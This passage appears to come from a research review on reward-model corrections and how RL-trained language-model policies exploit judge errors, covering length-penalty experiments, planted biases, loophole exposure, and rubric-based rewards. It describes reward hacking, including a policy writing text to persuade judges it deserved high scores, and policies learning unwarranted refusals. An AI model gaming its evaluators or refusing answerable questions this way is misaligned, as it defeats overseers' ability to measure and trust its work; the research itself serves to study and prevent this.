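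The loss of quality in the last column of the table depends on how the two policies are compared. Removing a term reduces the spread of the scores, here from a standard deviation of 1.53 to 1.12, so the same KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, at a KL divergence of 0.63 nats instead of 1.18. Lamparth and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend a version of the correction that restores the original spread. In the example, this multiplies every shift by 1.37 and raises quality above its uncorrected level. Confidence rises in both comparisons, but quality falls only when the spread is not restored, because the correction then weakens the optimisation.

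### Other outcomes of a correction

In this kind of example, a correction that removes a length weight of $a$ changes the average of every other feature by $-a/\beta$ times that feature's covariance with length in the starting policy's answers. The table shows the possible outcomes when $a$ and $\beta$ are both 1, with names slightly simplified from those of Lamparth and colleagues.

| Covariance of length and quality | Covariance of length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
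|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | Bias substitution (harmful) |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the true reward improves, and the other change is visible only if confidence is measured. Overcorrection can happen either because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help, or because length carried real information about quality, in which case any correction of this kind loses some of that information.

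The score and the correction are the same in all six rows, so a corrected reward model can work well with one starting policy and badly with another. For the same reason, tests on audit data alone cannot distinguish these outcomes, as Lamparth and colleagues prove.

The choice of audit data can also change the outcome. In one simulation, the score depends on length through a curve, $\ell + \ell^2$, where $\ell$ is length in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The developer corrects for this by fitting a straight line to the audit answers and subtracting it from the score. If the audit answers have the same average length as the policy's, the fitted slope is 1.0 and the correction penalises length. If they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, they lie mostly on the falling part of the curve, so the slope is −1.4 and the correction rewards length.

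Both versions use the same reward model and starting policy, but the true reward falls by 0.10 with the first correction and rises by 0.14 with the second. The second correction improves quality only because longer answers happen to be slightly better in this simulation. Lamparth and colleagues call this dependence *audit-distribution sensitivity*.

Their definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the simulation they use to illustrate harmful substitution, the average of the second feature falls by 0.16 even though the score rewards that feature, so the policy relies on it less than before. To show that a correction has strengthened another bias, a developer also has to check that the feature moved in the direction the score rewards.

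The definition also uses only averages. A policy that became more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones could have the same average confidence as before, so the change would go unnoticed.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens. They trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable.

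The policies were then tested on other tasks. On TriviaQA, each policy gave an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. The sycophancy test measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets for the most important results.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
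|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

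With the highest penalty, the policy was right less often but stated more confidence, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. The drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence appeared only with the penalty. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as a spurious feature, which makes this a case of harmful substitution.

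They have a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence. Reward models tend to mark down hedged answers, as Fein and colleagues found for this reward model among others. Hedging also makes answers longer. At the highest length penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by another 0.8 points, so a policy that leaves it out avoids both deductions.

But Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They did not measure whether hedges became rarer or whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence on the final policy's scores. A stated probability on a trivia question also differs from a confident tone in an ordinary answer.

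The policy became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 without the penalty to 0.43 with the highest penalty. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. If confidence had stayed the same, the result would count as overcorrection, so the case for substitution depends on the 0.04 rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions, which would also lower accuracy, though they consider this unlikely.

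The size of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, and a penalty of 4 was enough to reverse that growth. At that setting, the intervals for accuracy and confidence overlap with those for training without a penalty, though Lamparth and colleagues suggest that four seeds may have been too few to detect a real effect. The clear harm came from a penalty of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Learned corrections aim to cancel a measured bias, so the penalty of 4 is probably the closer comparison, and the evidence of harm there is weak.

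### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues studied this using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other users had decided the poster was at fault, and collected 14,375 replies from eight language models. A judge then labelled whether each reply endorsed the poster's behaviour.

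Replies that endorsed the person's actions were on average 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than those that did not, after accounting for differences between models and prompts (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This may be because it takes longer to explain to people why they are at fault. The models also gave yes-or-no verdicts when asked separately, and these had no reliable relation to the length of the replies.

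Removing a reward for length could increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the kind of sycophancy and the kind of prompt. If the relation were as simple as in the worked example, endorsing replies would become more common. In *The Granularity Gap*, however, sycophancy scores rose with length overall but fell with length when users wanted validation. A length correction could therefore reduce flattery on some prompts and increase it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

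The training experiment is a poor test of this possibility. It measured whether the policy gave up correct answers under pressure, which is different from siding with someone in a personal dispute. The starting model also already gave up 65% of its correct answers, which Lamparth and colleagues note left little room for an increase.

### Two learned corrections under best-of-n

The training experiment used a penalty rather than a learned correction. Lamparth and colleagues tested two learned corrections, the local regression from Huang and colleagues and the projection from Fein and colleagues, by applying them to best-of-n selection with five reward models.

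On AlpacaEval, the local regression nearly eliminated the correlation between length and score when all prompts were pooled, but not within individual prompts. The table shows the within-prompt correlations. It also shows the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen using each corrected score against answers chosen using the uncorrected score, where 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, local regression | Correlation, projection | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, projection |
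|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The local regression reversed the preference for longer answers in all three Skywork models. The answers it selected were slightly better for two of the five reward models, slightly worse for two, and about the same for the fifth. The projection moved every correlation towards zero and improved the selected answers for four of the five models.

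The correlation within prompts is a better measure of what best-of-n responds to, but it doesn't predict whether the answers improve. The local regression produced both its largest reversal and its largest gain in the smallest Skywork model. The projection nearly eliminated the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, yet it produced the largest loss in the table for that model.

On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the local regression introduced a bias towards longer answers in the four newer reward models. Before the correction, the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt was close to zero for all four (−0.024 to 0.030). Afterwards, it ranged from 0.074 to 0.146. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. For DeBERTa, the correction reduced the correlation from 0.297 to 0.015, but accuracy did not improve (32.8% before, 32.3%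 after).

Differences between prompts could explain how a correction creates a length bias. Suppose an easy problem has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 5, and a hard problem has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 2. Length doesn't affect the score within either problem, but a straight line fitted to all four answers falls by 1.2 points per hundred words because the hard problem has longer answers and lower scores. Subtracting that line gives the longer answer to each problem an advantage of 1.2 points. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is now zero, but best-of-n will choose the longer answer to each problem.

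A developer can avoid this error by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the correction. In the example, the fitted slope is then zero, so the correction does not change the scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of correction.

The re-tests do not show the local regression at its best. Lamparth and colleagues used one setting for all five reward models, while Huang and colleagues let users adjust the strength of the correction for their own data. Huang and colleagues also reported gains from DPO training, which show that a curve fitted across all prompts can still improve a policy.

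Neither re-test measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from substitution. The losses still show that a learned correction can pass its own test and make selection worse.

### How general the evidence is

Only one training run described here measured a second bias directly, and it used one small policy, one reward model, one collection of prompts and a penalty set by hand. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also trained their policies for only 600 steps, updating small added sets of weights instead of the full model. The experiment doesn't show whether larger policies would lose less factual accuracy when they write shorter answers, or would find more ways to exploit the score.

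Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a fixed length penalty and a different reward model. Their win rates still fell late in training. The remaining problem was excessive caution, with the policies refusing requests they should have answered. This is almost the reverse of overconfidence, which suggests it is hard to predict how a policy will shift. But the evidence consists of examples and includes no comparison with policies trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

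Substitution requires a score that rewards several spurious features and a starting policy whose answers link those features. These conditions are common, and length, confidence and sycophancy meet both in at least some data. Substitution is therefore reasonable to expect, but this doesn't show how often it happens or how much harm it does. The corrections from Li and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues improved their policies, but those improvements could be clean or contaminated successes. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to tell which.

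### Correcting several features at once

One response is to correct the second bias too. In the worked example, setting the weights on both length and confidence to zero makes the score reward only quality. Confidence then stays where it started, and quality rises by 1.0. Length still rises by 0.3, because better answers tend to be longer. At the same KL divergence as the uncorrected policy, quality rises by 1.53, compared with 1.37 when only length is corrected and 1.30 with no correction. No other score could raise quality more at that KL divergence.

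When corrections are linear terms subtracted from a fixed score, their order makes no difference, and correcting two features in turn gives the same result as correcting them together. This doesn't hold if the developer combines different methods, such as a curve for length and a projection for confidence, or estimates the second correction inside a reward model that the first has already changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting both results when they differ.

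The joint correction works well in the example because the developer knows every feature that the score rewards. Suppose the score also has a third bias, towards invented detail, and confident answers in the starting policy tend to contain less invented detail (a covariance of −0.4). Correcting the second bias by removing the weight of 0.5 on confidence then increases invented detail by 0.2.

Real reward models have such preferences. Lamparth and colleagues trained with the Skywork reward model and cite an audit of it by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026). The audit tested 17 features by rewriting answers without changing their length. For 10 of the features, the reward model gave higher scores to versions that a strong judge rated lower. These features included triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. A correction for length, confidence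 and sycophancy would not remove these preferences, although the auditors caution that a policy trained on the reward model won't necessarily learn any of the features.

Correcting more features can also remove more of the real signal. If long answers contain both useful explanation and flattery, a joint correction for length and sycophancy may remove some of the reward for the explanation.

Measuring more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests ten unrelated features for changes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed even if none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept false alarms in their classification because they would rather flag too many cases than miss real ones.

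They advise developers to track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimised policy's answers, and to limit any claim that no substitution occurred to the features they measured. Their training experiment covered those three, but not formatting, politeness or refusals.

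## Which judge errors trained policies exploit

A judge has more biases than a developer can list and correct, so it would help to know in advance which of the remaining ones a policy will exploit. Some large errors do no harm because the policy never produces the answers that trigger them. But a dozen wrong verdicts can change how a policy responds to a whole class of questions.

### Biases planted on purpose

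In ordinary training, nobody can observe the true reward and the judge's biases overlap, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric in the usual way. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The policy trains on the combined score:

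$$\tilde r(x,y) = s(x,y) + \alpha\, b(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main runs). Anyone who knew the feature could subtract the bonus exactly, so the experiment shows what happens to a bias that a correction has missed.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time: a preference for particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They tested each bias on two tasks, instruction following and health advice, and the policy exploited it in six of the eight settings. The policy never exploited blessings in instruction following or layout in health advice, perhaps because those features were too rare there for it to come across them.

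They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which two signals had each passed its threshold: the gap between the combined and ordinary scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
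| Health advice | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Particular layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with real success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones had it, the ratio would be 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association.

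Wang and colleagues use *discoverability* to mean how soon a policy finds a bias, and they link it to this ratio. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so training on the ordinary score discouraged it at first.

The pattern rests on six runs. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, just short of conventional significance with so few runs, and the two lowest ratios both belong to self-praise. The biases with early onset had ratios close to 1. The runs therefore show that the policy was slow to find a feature negatively associated with success, but they are weaker evidence about features strongly associated with it. The ordering held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of the runs.

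*Exploitability* is how quickly the policy increases its use of a bias after discovering it. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was layout, whose share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspected that the layout was hard for a small model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly to write answers with each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time for the layout and 95% to 100% for the other three. Their explanation is reasonable, but it accounts for only one slow run.

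Exploiting judge errors made policies perform worse. Training on health advice with the ordinary score alone raised the policy's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such a loss may not show up on a general benchmark. After the policy learned to praise itself on the instruction-following task, its score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, barely changed (10.3 before training, 10.5 after).

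### How often a policy meets a flaw

If rarity protected two of CHERRL's planted biases from exploitation, frequency should help predict which flaws a policy exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using flaws that judges already have. A judge that compares a policy's answer to a maths problem with the correct one will sometimes accept text that contains no solution. Lyu and colleagues sorted such text into 14 kinds. Before training, they measured how often the policy wrote each kind and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates to get what they call *exposure*.

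Suppose training grades 256 answers per step. One kind of answer that should fail makes up 2% of the total and passes 60% of the time, so it earns about three undeserved rewards per step. Another kind passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.5% of answers, so it earns about one. The second error would look worse in a test of the judge alone, but training rewards the policy more often for the first.

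The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that flaw in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's frequency alone in two. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

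In one comparison, overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judge policies would exploit more. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against a judge and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on fixed answers (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of empty answer more than 60% of the time, while the original accepted them 13% and 37% of the time.

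Exploitation also depended on the prompts. It occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Under GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight passes, its reward is 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If six pass, each is only 0.5 above. On a hard problem, an undeserved pass is often the only pass in its group, so it moves the policy much further than one on an easier problem would.

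Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer, as a developer might patch a known flaw. In all four, the policy exploited a different flaw instead, which exposure had correctly predicted in three of the runs. But exposure predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits. In several runs, the policy later shifted to another flaw, usually one that the judge accepted more often.

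Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write such text, because it almost never does so unprompted (19 times in about 175,000 answers). Without this fine-tuning, the model exploited no judge errors within 300 training steps. Policies need no such preparation to exploit biases toward length, confidence and flattery, because ordinary answers already have these traits. This suggests that the biases developers correct most often are also the ones policies encounter most often.

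### How a judge's doubt becomes a policy's rule

A judge can also wrongly reject good answers. This gives the policy nothing to exploit in the usual sense, but the policy can still learn something false from it. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using short factual questions that the policy could answer or decline by saying it didn't know. The reward for answering was 1 if the judge accepted the answer and 0 if not, and the reward for declining was 0.5. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward only when the judge is more likely than not to accept.

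Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 814 runs with different graders. Most of the judges were models about the same size as the policies. These judges were given no reference answer and output a probability that the policy's answer was correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, one such judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to decline, so they raised the threshold. In the strictest case, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

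With that strict judge, the Llama policy learned to decline almost every question about the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Before training, it could name 187 of these capitals, none of which appeared in the training questions. Afterwards, it declined to name 98% of them, though it still answered questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had declined, so it had kept most of that knowledge.

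The cause was 12 of the 750 training questions, on which the policy correctly named the capitals of former states. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. To confirm this, Yue and Vance built graders that copied a judge's rejections, then set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. In one test, the copied judge accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. In that test, the policy declined to name 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

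At the strict threshold, the judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about former states, compared with between 54% and 92% of correct answers about present-day ones. The reward scheme explains how this partial bias could lead a policy to decline the whole category. If a policy can tell what kind of question it faces but not which answers the judge will accept, it does best to decline every question in a category where the judge accepts fewer than half of its answers. Llama did roughly that, declining 62% to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals where its own judge would have accepted the correct answer.

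Setting a judge's overall leniency correctly does not always prevent the problem. Yue and Vance set the threshold for each of four judges so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key. With two of these judges, the Llama policy still lost 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it knew, while with the other two it lost 3% and 7%. With random rejections at the same rate, it lost 4% to 5%, so the large losses came from which answers the judges got wrong.

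Using several judges did not help, because most of them rejected the same answers. At the strict setting, a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. The two policies then declined 85% and 95% of the category.

This is a serious difficulty for any correction fitted to averages. Matching the judge's acceptance rate to the answer key's is the same kind of check as testing whether the mean residual is zero. The 12 verdicts can change the average over 750 questions by at most 1.6 percentage points. If the judge is wrong about a quarter of the answers, the standard error of that average is about 1.8 points, so even labels for the whole training set might not reveal the problem. An audit of 50 random answers, the lower end of what Landesberg and Narayan suggest for a first test, would contain fewer than one of the 12 on average.

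The usual measures of the trained policies also looked normal, since the strict judges had changed only which questions the policies declined. Per hundred new questions, policies trained with strict judges declined 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and declined equally often overall.

When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the policy memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about the form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs that tested this, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also wrote longer answers to new questions. This happens because a policy can exploit a preference for length on any question, and the same should be true of a preference for formatting or a confident tone.

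Yue and Vance found the same kind of loss in a second category, questions about which country something is in. But both categories consist of short factual questions, and the policies were small. An attempt to repeat the effect on a task about refusing requests did not settle whether open-ended answers show the same pattern, because the judges' rejections did not concentrate in any category.

### Judges that reason before scoring

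One natural way to improve a judge is to have it reason in writing before it scores an answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without this step in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and those with reasoning had up to 8 billion. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

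The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then learned to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally well on fixed answers. The agreement figures below use Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

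| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Stayed well short of the training judge's scores |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Stayed well short of the training judge's scores |
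| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet policies still overoptimised against it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge had lower agreement than either 14-billion-parameter judge, but the gold judge scored the policies trained with it far higher. Agreement on fixed answers was therefore almost useless for predicting training outcomes. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in gold score and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

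The results so far favour reasoning judges, but the gold judge's scores rose in an odd way, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found that the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked and was consistently writing text designed to persuade a judge that its response deserved a high score. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this specific behaviour, but it still gave the answers high scores.

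The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this Llama policy, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). The trick worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. The other two policies did not do as well as this one.

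A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Both scores include the benchmark's style control, which corrects for length and formatting much as AlpacaEval corrects for length. Without it, the policy scored above 95%. The correction removed only a few points because the policy's advantage had little to do with style. Corrected benchmarks had failed in this way before. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave one constant answer to every prompt and reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

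Distillation probably explains why policies trained with the reasoning judges also fooled the gold judge. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge is likely to share its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them can fool both. Without distillation, the policies exploited weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, and this showed in its scores. A training method can therefore score better with a gold judge simply because the training judge resembles it. In this experiment, only reading the answers revealed that the policies had fooled the gold judge.

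### Errors in applying a rubric and omissions from it

Many developers now break a judge's task into smaller parts. For each prompt they write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum safe dose", and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. As Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe it, the reward is usually a weighted sum:

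$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Each $c_k$ is a criterion with weight $w_k$, and $s$ is the judge's verdict on that criterion. This reward can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but had no influence on training. Any difference between the training judge and the panel therefore reflects how they applied the rubrics rather than the rubrics themselves.

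Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the credit the policy gained late in training was undeserved. Testing the judge on fixed answers would have given little warning of this. On answers from the untrained policy, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria. These are shares of all criteria, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of new credits, but new credits are what training adds. The medical experiment showed the same rise in undeserved credit when repeated with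 policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, inferred something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. The policy produced more answers of the kinds the judge already misread, without finding a new kind of flaw.

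A stronger judge therefore helps substantially with this first problem. On HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by asking the panel to compare the trained policy's answers with the base model's, with and without the rubric. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The same strong judges made both comparisons, so applying the rubric more accurately would not remove this conflict.

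On separate scales from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained policy's answers as more complete (up 1.07 points) but less factually correct (down 0.85), less relevant (down 1.10) and much less concise (down 2.91). The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers met more of the criteria for including something (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding something (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Answers also grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

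So the rubric in effect rewarded length, although no criterion mentioned it. Subtracting a length term might restore some concision, but not accuracy. The link between the rubrics' weights and the worse answers is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights and retrain.

The preference for the base model should also be interpreted with some caution. Judges without a rubric might penalise length more than people would, as some of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested seem to. That could explain part of the 78.4%, but it would not explain the lower ratings for factual correctness as easily. No people compared the whole answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting. Still, the stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical questions and cut it by four fifths on science questions.

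### Whether better judges solve the problem

These experiments support the idea that developers should put their effort into better judges. In Yue and Vance's study, neither policy lost any of its capitals when trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, or with a small judge that could see the correct answer. Wang (2026) found further evidence in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small policies on GSM8K maths problems with judges that saw no reference answer. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters. The second column is the chance that the judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one before training.

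| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

Across 12 pairs of judge and policy, more accurate judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers that training produced (a rank correlation of −0.69), but they did not make the policies any better. No pair improved by more than 4 points on new problems at any stage. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, could have improved more, since training on the correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even when trained on the correct answers, so the judges do not explain its lack of progress.

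Even the best judge in the table, the 7-billion-parameter one, got worse as the policies' answers changed during training. With its threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers, it accepted 16% of the smaller policy's incorrect answers and 22% of the larger one's before training. Later in training, these rates rose to 47% and 54%. The incorrect answers it accepted were fluent solutions with an arithmetic error, whereas Lyu and colleagues studied empty text.

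Combining judges is a cheaper way to improve judging, but the errors they share limit the benefit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on their own verdicts about maths answers, in a setting that discouraged written reasoning. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors.

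A better judge usually means one with a lower error rate, and that measure misses what matters most. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, both at random. The average difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one is then

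$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% wrong acceptances and 20% wrong rejections, $J$ is 0.7. The policy still learns to prefer good answers, but the signal is only 70% as strong as it would be without errors. Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word. The policy did not exploit another trigger that worked only half the time.

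A correction that removes much of a judge's random error improves its accuracy and speeds up learning, but may leave every exploitable error in place. Removing one common bias can help more than the gain in accuracy suggests, unless the policy can exploit another bias of similar exposure.

One of Yue and Vance's graders is an especially clear example of the point about accuracy, because it had no knowledge beyond the policy's own. It sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 samples agreed. Policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key, and declined only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they had known. The method needs some labelled answers to set the agreement threshold, and it only suits questions with short answers.

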